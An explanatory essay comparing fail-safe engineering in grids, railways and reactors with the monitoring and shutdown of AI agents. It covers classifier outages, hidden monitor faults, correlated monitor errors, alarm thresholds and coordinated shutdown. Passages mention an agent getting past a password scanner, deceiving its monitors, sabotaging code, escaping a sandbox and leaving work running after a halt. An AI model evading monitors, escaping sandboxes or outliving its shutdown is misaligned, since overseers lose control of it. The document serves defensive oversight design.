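A longer outage makes a demand more likely, but it may also make the halt more expensive. Suppose a halt costs $5,000 for the restart plus $500 for every hour the system is idle, while a missed halt costs $10 million. With two demands a year, continuing to run costs an average of about $2,280 per hour of outage. Halting saves about $1,780 an hour after idle costs, so it recovers the restart cost in about 2.8 hours. Halting would therefore make sense for an outage likely to last all day, but not for one likely to last ten minutes. An operator seldom knows the length in advance, but can wait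 a little before halting to filter out the shortest interruptions.

The number of outages can matter as much as their total length. *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (NSPE, 2026), an article from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, points out that a promise of 99.9% uptime still allows about 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime a year. If there are two demands for a halt each year, an average of only 0.002 a year would fall within that downtime. If the downtime came as 100 interruptions of about five minutes each, halting on loss would cause 50,000 halts for every missed halt it prevented. If it came as one long outage, the ratio would be 500 to one. A single outage can also exceed the whole annual allowance, as the 12-hour failure of a US mobile network did in February 2024.

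The system can also miss a halt when the link works, because the monitor may not detect the danger. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) evaluates a system that supervises AI agents controlling robots, and its monitor missed 38.7% of violations. If a halt were needed 1,000 times, a monitor with that error rate would miss 387 even with a perfect link. If the link worked 99.9% of the time and the system kept running whenever it was lost, that would add fewer than one missed halt. In that situation, a better monitor would prevent far more missed halts than a stricter rule for lost links.

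All these figures assume that outages and demands are independent, but on power grids they often are not. Hodder and colleagues give the example of an optical fibre inside the ground wire that runs above a power line. If the wire breaks, it can cut the link and fall onto the line, causing a fault at almost the same moment. If one outage in 20 coincided with a demand, halting would be the better choice once a missed halt was about 20 times as harmful as a needless one, instead of 4,380 times.

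An AI agent and its monitor can also fail together, for example because they run on the same overloaded machines. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) identifies designing systems whose monitors fail independently of agents as a key challenge. A demand during an outage would be even more likely if the agent had caused the outage.

### AI agents without a working monitor

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, applies halt on loss to individual actions. In its auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks those it judges unsafe. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that this review can run on a server. If the server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it. Claude Code can also end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

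During an outage, the agent can still read most files and make most edits in its working directory, because auto mode never sends these actions to the classifier. It can also run some commands that the user has approved in advance, such as running a test suite. It loses its more dangerous abilities, since it cannot run most other commands or reach the network. The remaining actions are monitored no less closely than before the outage.

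Claude Code responds differently to other kinds of loss. If the server does not offer reviews for a session at all, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier. If auto mode is unavailable when a session begins, the session starts in a manual mode where a person must approve most actions.

The rule for subagents, helper agents that do part of a task, is closer to continue on loss. The classifier normally reviews a subagent's work when the subagent finishes. If the classifier is unavailable at that point, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The risk is limited because each of the subagent's actions has gone through the usual checks, but the note does not force the main agent to verify anything.

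Claude Code also avoids treating every brief fault as an outage. Anthropic says the tool retries temporary failures, such as time-outs and overloaded servers, up to ten times with increasing pauses before showing an error. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, when an action does not run, the message shows whether the action was judged unsafe or the verdict was missing. The distinction matters because a user can correct a mistaken judgement by adding a trusted website or an exception to the rules, but neither change would restore a broken link.

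The cost comparison shows why a reduced mode can be better than either a full halt or normal operation. Suppose one agent session in 1,000 needs to be halted in any given hour, and pausing an agent for an hour costs $5. Halting when the link is lost then saves money on average if a missed halt would cost more than $5,000. Reading a file in a sealed test environment would seldom do that much damage, but publishing a company's passwords could easily do more. The operator can therefore let the agent keep reading files but cut off its network access.

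An outage of a shared monitor affects many agents at once. With 1,000 agents at the same rate, the operator should expect about one demand during an hour-long outage, and the chance of at least one is 63% if the demands are independent. Pausing all the agents also costs 1,000 times as much as pausing one, so the ratio that justifies a halt stays the same. But the operator now chooses between a certain cost of $5,000 and a more than even chance of a missed halt, which is harder to dismiss as remote.

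The blocking rule could also work for AI agents. A simple program on the agent's machine, such as a password scanner, could pause the agent after every match unless a more capable remote monitor cleared the match within a few seconds. During an outage the scanner would still stop the agent, but every false match would cause a needless pause. The unblocking rule is a worse fit because lock-out leaves the system running. A power line usually has slower backup protection after lock-out, but an AI agent may have none, so its window should end in a pause or a reduced mode.

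Agents that direct other agents add another link that can fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a coordinating agent tell its subagents to shut down when it is shut down. A subagent that has lost contact would not receive that message, so the framework also recommends time limits after which these orphaned subagents stop by themselves. With a limit of one hour, an orphaned subagent could still run for almost an hour. Capping the number of subagents and their resource use restricts what they can do in the meantime.

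### When stopping is dangerous

Halt on loss can be dangerous because some systems cannot stop safely. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, and a ventilator that stops may kill the patient. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* acknowledges that its own design, which halts all of a robot's actions if the supervising software crashes, could cause a failure during a time-critical task.

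Software can also be dangerous to leave halfway through a change. Suppose an agent is replacing the password of a hospital's database, and has changed it on the database but not yet in the programs that use it. If the agent halts then, doctors lose access to their patients' records, even though every part of the computer system is working.

If one of Ontario's less critical power lines loses both fast protection systems, grid operators normally disconnect it, but they leave it running if disconnecting it would harm customers.

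For most such systems, designers can answer the objection by defining a reduced mode in advance. The hospital's agent could finish the password change already under way, or restore the old password, and then wait. A car could slow down and leave the road at the next safe place. The rule should state which actions remain available, for how long, and what has to happen before normal operation resumes. Without a time limit, an agent could keep "finishing" a task indefinitely while nobody was monitoring it.

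The reduced mode also has to work without the link. NSPE's article gives the example of programmable logic controllers, the small computers that control industrial machinery. A controller on a chemical reactor can close a valve without contacting a central system, because its control logic and safety rules are stored on site. In many newer AI systems, by contrast, the model runs on the machine but the rules that constrain it are enforced from a distant data centre. If the connection fails, the model can keep making decisions without those rules.

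A manoeuvre meant to be safe can cause harm if the system detects its surroundings incorrectly. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi stopped but did not detect that she was trapped underneath. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her more than 20 feet. Its network connection was working throughout. Pulling over is often a sensible reduced mode for a car, but here staying still would have been safer.

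Security measures may also conflict with a reduced mode. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists as an open question whether defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions in a text that hijack an agent) are compatible with mechanisms for safely scaling back a system's operation. For example, a defence might cut off all of an agent's network access when the agent needs it to restore the hospital's old password.

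Returning to normal operation can also be dangerous. In 2023, driverless trucks at the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Australia lost contact with their central system. While the link was down, an excavator operator lowered his bucket to the ground and left his cab. He was on his way back when the link returned and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. A restoration timer like the one in GE's relay would have shown only that the link was steady. Someone, or a sensor on the truck, also needed to check that the way was clear before the truck moved.

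## Hidden faults, regular tests and redundant monitors

The rules for a lost link take effect only if the receiver detects the loss. A hidden fault doesn't trigger them, because messages keep arriving on time. The fault shows only when someone runs a test or when the system should halt but keeps running.

### Faults that pass every link check

Suppose an engineer wants a monitor to raise an alarm at a risk score of 0.7 but types 7 instead. Scores never exceed 1, so the monitor can no longer raise an alarm, but it still sends heartbeats and "all clear" messages as regularly as before.

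Wrong settings are common on power grids. WECC and ReliabilityFirst help oversee the reliability of the North American grid. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41% of the wrong operations by protection equipment in the western grid to incorrect settings, and 14% to relay failures. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* lists 23 cases of incorrect settings among 133 wrong operations in its region. Another 15 were "as-left" errors, in which workers left equipment in the wrong condition after a job. These counts include only faults that led to a wrong operation, so a setting that would block a necessary trip is not counted until a short circuit occurs and the relay fails to trip.

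A bypass left in after maintenance has the same effect. Technicians often disconnect a trip circuit during a test to avoid opening a working breaker, and someone has to remember to reconnect it. McDonald, Dolezilek and Dolezilek (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, describe a fault in São Paulo in 2019 that stayed live for 110 seconds. The main breaker failed to open, and so did the protection that should then have tripped a backup breaker. They suggest as a possible cause that someone may have disabled the backup trip circuit for a test and forgotten it. A developer investigating false alarms could make the same mistake by setting a monitor to record alarms without halting anything, and then leaving it that way.

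A monitor can also receive the wrong stream. If someone connects it to the logs of a test environment, it will correctly report that nothing dangerous is happening there. Address checks do not detect this fault because they show only that a message came from the right monitor, not that the monitor is reading the right records.

The receiver may even get a false "all clear". Programmers sometimes write software that returns zero when it cannot process a record. If zero also means "no risk", every record the monitor fails to read is reported as safe, and the receiver cannot tell that report from a real verdict.

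Spare equipment can also hide faults. Some substations send a copy of every message over each of two networks, and the receiver uses whichever copy arrives first. If one network fails, messages still arrive over the other, so nothing appears to be wrong. McDonald and colleagues argue that the standard for this method provides no uniform way to detect the loss, so it can go unnoticed until the second network also fails and messages stop arriving.

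They prefer sending a separate message over each network and having the receiver monitor both. They cite a design guide for automatic grid-protection schemes that requires an alarm whenever any part loses its backup. Their argument rests on cases and industry statistics, so it does not establish how often backups are missing without anyone noticing. One of the three also works for a relay manufacturer.

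### The Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009 a train on the Washington Metro ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the crash to a false signal that the track was empty.

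The Metro's control system divides the line into sections and detects trains with a track circuit in each. A transmitter at one end of the section sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, a relay energises and the system treats the section as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay de-energises and the system treats the section as occupied. This is a de-energise-to-safe design, because a failed transmitter or a cut cable also makes the section appear occupied.

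The designers had not allowed for a signal that reached the receiver without passing through the rails. Transistors in the transmitter's amplifier were producing stray pulses, an effect called parasitic oscillation. The pulses travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver in the same control room. The transmitter's coded signal drove the pulses, so they had the right timing and the receiver registered the track as empty.

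The fault became dangerous five days before the crash, when a crew replaced a component of the track circuit and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% before the relay would pick up reliably. At that setting, the stray pulses were strong enough to hold the relay up while a train stood in the section. Investigators later tested the circuit at 30% and 60%, and it detected trains at both settings.

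For those five days the circuit missed almost every train without causing a crash. An undetected train received no speed command, so it slowed down, but it coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again. On the day of the crash, one train was already moving slowly behind another and came to a stop entirely inside the faulty section, which was 738 feet long. The system then sent the train behind it a command to accelerate to 55 miles an hour.

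Across the network, the control centre's computer raised about 3,000 alarms a week because a section appeared empty although a train had to be there, and about 5,000 a week because an empty section appeared occupied. The transit authority had classed these alarms as minor, and the software cleared them without anyone having to respond. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to recognise the danger.

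The circuit had also passed a quarterly test on the day the new component went into service. Technicians laid a wire with the electrical resistance of an axle across the rails, ten feet inside the transmitter end, and the circuit detected it. After the crash, investigators repeated the test at three points. The circuit detected the wire at the transmitter end, only intermittently at the receiver end and not at all in the middle. The leader of the installation crew said that her crew had tested all three points successfully, but the recorded data were too erratic to confirm this.

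The authority had already seen this kind of fault in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains, one after the other. The operators of the following trains saw the danger and braked by hand, stopping about 50 feet and 20 feet short. Engineers then instructed technicians to test the middle of each circuit as well, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed four years later knew of the new procedure.

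The engineers had also written a program that searched the train records for impossible movements. A four-car train cannot completely leave a section within three seconds of entering the next one. If the records show the first section as empty sooner than that, its circuit must have stopped detecting the train. When investigators had the old Rosslyn records examined, they found that the circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, the earliest date with data.

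The engineers recommended running the program once a month, but the authority could find no record that anyone had. Even a monthly run would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days before the crash. After the crash, the authority ran the program twice a day.

### How often to test

A simple formula shows how much the interval between tests matters. Suppose a part fails silently at an average rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of *T*. A failure is about equally likely at any moment between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The average chance that the part is dead when needed is therefore about

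λ × *T*/2.

A part that fails silently once per 1,000 days on average will be in an undetected failed state about 1.5% of the time if it is tested monthly (0.001 × 15), and 0.05% if it is tested daily. This calculation multiplies the failure rate λ by half the test interval *T*, which is a good approximation when failures are rare compared with tests. For a test every 1,000 days, it gives 50%, whereas the exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*), gives about 37%.

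The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault, but the Washington test did not find them all. Suppose the routine test finds 90% of faults, and the other 10% remain until a thorough annual inspection. These faults last half a year on average and contribute 0.1 × 0.001 × 182.5, or about 1.8%, however often staff run the routine test.

| Interval between routine tests | Chance of a dead part, if tests find every fault | Chance of a dead part, if tests find 90% and a yearly inspection finds the rest |
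|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 7 days | 0.35% | 2.1% |
| 1 day | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| 1 hour | 0.002% | 1.8% |

A complete test every month works better here than an incomplete one every hour. Once tests are fairly frequent, adding a new kind of test case helps more than repeating the old ones more often. For an AI monitor, the tests could include test records from each type of job and each log source.

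Testing can also take a part out of service. A test of length *d* then adds *d*/*T* to the chance that the part is unavailable, and the total is lowest when *T* = √(2*d*/λ). For a ten-minute test and one silent failure per 1,000 days, the best interval is about 3.7 days, and the part is unavailable 0.37% of the time. Daily tests would double that to 0.74%. An AI monitor can usually keep reading real sessions while it processes a test record, so its operator can test it far more often.

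Mistakes during testing are harder to avoid. If one test in 1,000 leaves the part disabled and the next test reveals it, the part is disabled for one interval in 1,000, whatever the interval's length. That adds 0.1%, twice the 0.05% that remains from ordinary silent failures under daily testing. Automating the test, including the step that puts the part back into service, removes some of these mistakes.

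The assumption that faults appear at a steady rate is also doubtful. In Washington the fault became dangerous during maintenance, and as-left errors always follow work on the equipment. Developers change AI monitors often, so testing a monitor completely after every change may help more than running routine tests more often.

Hidden faults matter most in monitors that rarely miss a demand when working. If a working relay misses one demand in 10,000, a 1.5% chance that it has failed accounts for nearly all its missed halts. If a working AI monitor misses 10% of demands, the same 1.5% chance of failure raises the total only to about 11.4%. Improving that monitor's detection would prevent more missed halts than testing it daily.

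### Voting with a failed monitor

A second or third monitor can cover for a hidden fault until a test finds it. Engineers name voting arrangements by how many of the monitors must agree, so two relays in parallel are "one of two", two in series are "two of two", and the three-relay vote is "two of three".

A faulty monitor changes the error rates of all three. The table uses the same illustrative 1% error rates as before, but shows the case where one monitor has failed unnoticed and is either silent or stuck on "danger".

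| Arrangement | One monitor silent: missed halts | One monitor silent: needless halts | One monitor stuck on "danger": missed halts | One monitor stuck on "danger": needless halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 1% | 1% | None | Halts at once |
| Two of two | 100% | None | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 1.99% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.99% |

A two-of-two arrangement is the most fragile, because one silent monitor blocks every halt and nothing reveals the fault. A two-of-three arrangement still works after one monitor goes silent, but both remaining monitors must then signal a halt, so it misses about twice as many demands as a single working monitor would.

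A protection scheme can adjust the voting among its relays when it detects that one has failed. *Electrical Switchgear Protection and Control Scheme Design Techniques* (Reed, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes circuits in which each relay continuously signals that it is healthy. If that signal stops, a two-of-two arrangement lets the remaining relay trip alone, and a two-of-three arrangement can let either of the remaining two do so. However, the adjustment depends on each relay's checks of its own hardware, so a relay with a wrong setting would still signal that it was healthy.

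The monitors' votes can expose such a relay. If two monitors out of three repeatedly raise an alarm while the third stays silent, the third probably has a fault, even if its heartbeat is perfect. By recording every disagreement, an operator can test the monitors continuously during real sessions with almost no extra work. This works only if real alarms are frequent enough, and it fails if two monitors share the same fault, because the healthy one then appears to be faulty.

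Reed and colleagues warn that if each healthy relay can act alone and the equipment also closes breakers automatically, one relay might keep closing a breaker while the other keeps opening it, until the breaker is damaged. They suggest ordinary two-of-three voting, without the adjustment, for circuits that close automatically. An AI operator could likewise let any one monitor halt a job but require two to agree before it restarts.

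### Failures that monitors share

Voting helps most when monitors fail independently. If three monitors each miss 1% of demands independently, a two-of-three vote misses 0.03%, as calculated earlier. Suppose a tenth of each monitor's failures have a common cause that disables all three. The vote then misses 0.1% of demands from that cause and about 0.02% from the remaining independent failures. The total is 0.12%, four times the figure for independent monitors.

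More monitors barely help after that, as a comparison with a group of five shows, in which three must agree.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two of three: missed halts | Three of five: missed halts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| One half | 0.51% | 0.50% |

The shared cause may be an ordinary part. A relay's outputs sit on plug-in cards, and in a two-of-three circuit each relay contributes two outputs. Reed and colleagues point out that if both outputs are on the same card, the failure of that card removes two of the three paths that can trip the breaker, rather than the one it would remove if they were on different cards. For AI monitors, the equivalent might be a program that collects logs for all of them. If it drops a record, none of the monitors can detect what that record contained.

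Using different designs protects against some shared faults but creates other problems. Reed and colleagues recommend identical logic in identical relays as a simple way to keep them from working against each other. A mistake in that logic would affect every relay. McDonald and colleagues rank two complete systems based on different technologies above two identical ones, because the same fault is less likely to disable both. They acknowledge that some owners avoid mixing technologies because they would have to train staff more and stock more kinds of parts.

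Even separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test inputs through 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Individual programs seldom failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent.

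One explanation is that some inputs are hard for any monitor to recognise. Suppose a tenth of dangerous sessions are hard, and two monitors each miss 90% of those but only 1% of the others. Each monitor then misses 9.9% of dangerous sessions overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1% of dangerous sessions. Instead, both miss 8.1%, because nearly all their errors fall on the hard sessions. Adding the second monitor therefore reduces missed sessions only from 9.9% to 8.1%, even though neither monitor influences the other.

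Language models have more in common than those students, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

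That result is a reason to doubt that two AI monitors fail independently, but it does not measure how likely both are to miss the same danger, which is the figure an operator needs. It measures agreement on wrong answers, and the models were answering test questions or screening job applications, while a monitor reads long records of an agent's actions.

An operator can measure the chance that two monitors miss the same dangerous session by testing both on the same sessions. Suppose monitor A misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous sessions. Monitor B, built on a similar model, also misses 100, and 60 of them are the same ones A misses. Monitor C, which uses network logs, misses 200, but only 30 of them are ones A also misses. If either monitor can trigger a halt, A and B together miss 60 sessions, while A and C miss 30. C is therefore the better monitor to pair with A, even though it misses more sessions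 than B on its own. This comparison holds only for the kinds of danger in the test, and an agent that deliberately deceives its monitors could make both fail together.

The timing of tests also affects how long shared faults stay hidden. If staff test three monitors on the same day every month, a fault common to all three lasts about 15 days on average before a test can detect it. If they test one monitor every ten days in rotation, the average falls to about five days with the same number of tests. Whoever finds the fault then has to check the other two monitors immediately.

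### Simple guards

Engineers can also put one of the checks in a component simple enough to verify thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on their experience with aircraft and other critical systems to recommend such components, which they call guards. A guard checks the main system's behaviour while it runs and steps in when that behaviour leaves a safe range. Engineers build and verify the guard separately from the main system.

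Bloomfield and Rushby start from the difference between making a system safer and knowing how safe it is. They have little doubt that adding a second, differently designed system improves reliability, but engineers find it very hard to calculate by how much because they cannot assume that the two systems fail independently. Testing a large AI model from the outside also gives little confidence, since nobody understands in detail how it produces its answers. A guard can improve both safety and confidence when checking a result is simpler than producing it.

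A guard can be simple because it does not need to monitor everything inside the system. Operators can judge the state of a nuclear reactor's core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. Similarly, without inferring an AI agent's goal, a guard could allow the agent to connect only to listed network addresses, or halt it if it deletes more than a set number of files in an hour.

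How well a check works depends heavily on what it checks. The scanner that OpenAI's agent got past was also fairly simple, but it had to recognise a password even when it was disguised. A guard that allows transfers only to listed addresses would block all others, whatever the data looked like.

A guard of this kind is also easier to test than an AI monitor, which can miss a test record even when it is working properly. A program that compares an address with a list should be right every time, so a single wrong answer shows that something has broken. Like any other part, the guard still needs regular tests, because staff can enter a wrong address or leave it switched off.

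Many dangerous actions do not cross any limit that engineers can state in advance. An agent might insert a subtle weakness into a program while using only permitted files and addresses. Detecting the weakness requires some understanding of the code, which a simple guard lacks, so an operator would still need an AI monitor or a human reviewer. The case for guards also rests mainly on experience with conventional systems, and Bloomfield and Rushby report no experiment in which guards reduced harm from AI agents.

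Thorough verification cannot correct a badly chosen rule either. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that its software met its requirements; the failures were in the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system that could push the nose down and relied on one sensor at a time. Its designers had not dealt with the danger of that sensor failing, and two aircraft crashed. Likewise, a guard that correctly limits an agent to 1,000 deletions an hour would still let it delete a company's only backup.

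## From alarm to completed halt

Even a well-chosen rule only alerts the operator that something is wrong. For the system to stop completely, someone or something has to assess the alarm, and the halt has to reach everything the system has started.

### Thresholds when danger is rare

Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine.

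The cause is the base rate, the share of sessions that are dangerous in the first place. If that share is *b*, the monitor's detection rate is *d* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are genuine is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* at 1 in 100,000, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one harmless session in 111,000, for half the alarms to be genuine. A threshold that strict would probably also miss many of the dangerous sessions.

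Human reviewers cannot easily make up the difference. At ten minutes each, 1,009 alarms take 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. Each reviewer would find a genuine alarm once every two or three days and dismiss about 110 false ones in between. Because dismissing an alarm would nearly always be right, reviewers may start doing it without reading the alarm.

Operators can reduce the load by screening sessions in stages. A cheap detector checks every session and passes the ones it flags to a more expensive model, which passes on those it also flags. Suppose the detector costs $0.001 a session, and the model costs $0.50 a session, catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

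| Design | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector alone | 9 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expensive model alone | 9 | 10,000 | $500,000 |
| Cheap detector, then expensive model | 8.1 | 10 | $1,500 |

One reviewer could now check all 18 alarms in three hours. But the system would miss about one more dangerous session a day, because both monitors have to flag a session to raise an alarm.

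Assuming independence is again optimistic, because both models may wrongly flag a harmless session that looks dangerous, such as a security test. If the expensive model wrongly flags 20% of the harmless sessions it receives, 200 false alarms a day remain.

The expensive model can discard a false alarm, but it never reads a session that the cheap detector has passed as harmless. This is a reason to set the cheap detector's threshold low. If the cheap detector catches 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the pair detects 8.9 of the ten dangerous sessions, raises 100 false alarms, and costs about $6,000 a day.

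The right setting also depends on whether the agents are being tested or are in ordinary use, a distinction Lu (2026) makes in *Safe AI Evaluation*. In selected high-risk tests, operators may record more detail and flag more uncertain events, accepting the extra review work. Monitors of deployed systems have to work at a much larger scale, so false alarms matter more.

### Responses that grow with confidence

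Stages also let the operator match the response to the evidence. The comparison used for a lost link applies here too. If *q* is the chance that an alarm is genuine, the harm a response would prevent if the alarm is genuine must be more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times the loss it would cause if the alarm is false. In the example, that ratio is 111 after the cheap detector's alarm and 1.2 once the expensive model confirms the alarm.

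If a dangerous session does $5,000 of damage on average, the cheap detector's alarm justifies a response that costs up to about $45. Cutting off the agent's network access for the minute the expensive model takes to check the session would usually cost less. If the expensive model also flags the session, the operator can justify spending up to about $4,000, which might cover stopping a whole evaluation.

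The severity of the possible consequences matters as well as confidence in the alarm. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the UK's cyber security agency advises basing the level of human involvement on the possible consequences of an agent's actions. Lu would have several supervisors, human or AI, assess a risky action before it runs. Lu also wants the design to specify when activity must stop without waiting for them to agree, such as when it could affect real systems or people outside a test.

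In a well-contained test, the operator may have a reason not to halt an agent immediately. An agent that has escaped an inner sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, may still be inside an outer one. Lu suggests that evaluators may let it continue, to learn whether it looks for another way out or recruits another agent. They should stop it if it might reach real systems, exceeds the agreed limits of the test or can no longer be monitored adequately. Letting the agent continue gives evaluators information they would miss by halting it early, but it is safe only if the agent cannot find a hole in the outer sandbox.

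### The time budget

Every stage of checking takes time. A halt prevents harm only if

detection + decision + transmission + stopping < time until the harm is done.

The table compares a relay, a reactor and an AI agent. The relay's figures are the time budget that Stevens and colleagues give for an Australian power line, and the reactor's are typical of large power reactors. The AI agent's first two figures are assumptions: one minute for a monitor to raise an alarm and 30 minutes for a person to review it. Its stopping time is from The Indian Express, which reports that OpenAI's Control Room can stop a model in 35 seconds.

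| System | Detection and decision | Transmission | Stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | 20 milliseconds | Up to 55 milliseconds | 45 milliseconds | 120 milliseconds |
| Nuclear reactor | Usually under a second | Negligible | 2 to 4 seconds for the control rods to drop | A few seconds |
| AI agent with human review | 31 minutes | About a second | 35 seconds | About 32 minutes |

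Human review takes up nearly all of the time between the alarm and the halt. If the AI agent performs one action every five seconds, it can perform about 380 more actions before it stops. Halving the time Control Room takes to stop the agent would prevent only three or four of them.

People can be slow to press a stop button even when the danger is obvious and the button is within reach. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a subway station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

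Review times also get longer when many alarms arrive together. Two reviewers who each handle six alarms an hour need five hours to clear 60 alarms, so the last agent in the queue runs for five hours after its alarm. The Australian framework *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight of systems with many agents can saturate faster than people can intervene. In August 2026, the chief technology officer of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for real-time oversight and warned against relying on detection after an incident.

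An operator can halt an agent sooner by pausing it when the alarm is raised and reviewing the alarm afterwards. The agent in the example would then stop about a minute and a half after it began to misbehave. However, harmless sessions that set off false alarms would also stay paused until they were reviewed. With a 30-minute review, the cheap detector's 1,000 false alarms would cause 500 hours of paused work a day, compared with five hours for the two-stage design. Reducing false alarms therefore makes it more practical to pause agents before review.

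Another option is to slow down the harm. Perez observes that no rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can keep that distance short enough. A cap on an agent's actions works the same way. An agent capped at 1,000 deletions an hour could delete about 530 files in the 32 minutes before it stopped. An operator willing to lose at most 100 files would need a cap of about 190 an hour.

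A reactor also shows that harm can continue after the stop. Once the control rods are in, radioactive material in the core still produces about 6 or 7% of full power, so the core needs cooling for days. At Fukushima in 2011 the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

### Sub-agents and leftover tasks

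Stopping an AI agent does not by itself stop other work the agent has started. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) notes that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task without anyone's help. An agent can also start a program, schedule an overnight job or send instructions to another agent.

Stopping an agent may even cause new activity. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal, or heartbeat, from the agent. A halt-on-loss rule also relies on a heartbeat, but here the loss starts a task instead of stopping one. Programmers have innocent reasons to write such a program, for example to let a spare agent take over after a crash.

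Lu's answer is coordinated shutdown. While the agents work, the environment records everything they start or delegate, and the permissions each task uses. A shutdown controller then uses these records to find and stop the related work. For an agent that is moving a company's customer records to a new database, it might proceed as follows:

1. It blocks the agent and its two sub-agents from starting anything new.
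2. It disables the program that would start if the agent's heartbeat stopped.
3. It hands any service that has to continue, such as the customers' login page, to a trusted replacement.
4. It stops the agent, the sub-agents and the program that is copying the records, and cancels a job scheduled for midnight.
5. It revokes their passwords and permissions, and removes saved instructions that could restart the work.

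Lu does not list the block on new work, but without it the agents could start more programs while the controller worked through its records.

These steps depend on complete records that the agents cannot change. If the records are incomplete, Lu accepts that the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks. For example, an operator who cannot tell which of 50 programs on a machine belong to the agent can still stop all 50. Lu proposes coordinated shutdown as a design pattern but reports no experiment with it, so nobody has shown how often it would leave something running.

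An orderly shutdown also takes time that an emergency may not allow. The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt agents immediately, as Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice also covers cutting the agents' network access and their contact with the infrastructure that runs the model. Cutting both makes sense because a program the agent has already started can go on sending data without the model. Without the network, that program can do damage only on the machines it can still reach.

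The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire quickly. If an agent works through an engineer's account, revoking its access locks out the engineer too, and the logs don't show which of them did what. If the controller misses a program whose password is valid for one hour, the program still loses access within the hour, whereas with a permanent password it would keep access until someone noticed. Leases make the permission to run expire in the same way.

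None of this works beyond the operator's own systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings. An organisation that governs every agent can stop them all. If several organisations share a platform under common rules, each can stop only its own agents. The same is true on the open internet, where no central authority can stop the others. If an agent has already emailed instructions to a supplier's agent, its operator can only ask the supplier to ignore them. Lu adds that a shutdown may not undo changes to another organisation's systems or recall information that has left the operator's own.

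The NCSC wants operators to make the source of an agent's activity easy for others to identify, so that a victim knows whom to call. In July 2026 Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing that the agents behind it belonged to OpenAI.

### Confirming that the halt took effect

A stop command can be sent without anything stopping, so grid engineers check by measuring the current. When a relay signals a breaker to open, a separate timer starts. If current is still flowing a fraction of a second later, the protection system opens the neighbouring breakers. This cuts power to more customers, but it also cuts off the current feeding the fault.

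Stopping an AI agent can leave many programs, schedules and sub-agents to check. Suppose a halt has to stop 20 of these and has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the failures are independent, all 20 stop in 82% of halts. If an independent check then finds 90% of those still active, and the operator stops what it finds, the share of complete halts rises to about 98%.

Lu assigns this check to a verifier separate from the software that carried out the shutdown. The verifier looks for running processes and pending tasks, and confirms that the agents' permissions no longer work. The agents and the shutdown software must not be able to alter the verifier's criteria or records. Otherwise a faulty controller could wrongly mark a task as cancelled, and the verifier would repeat the mistake.

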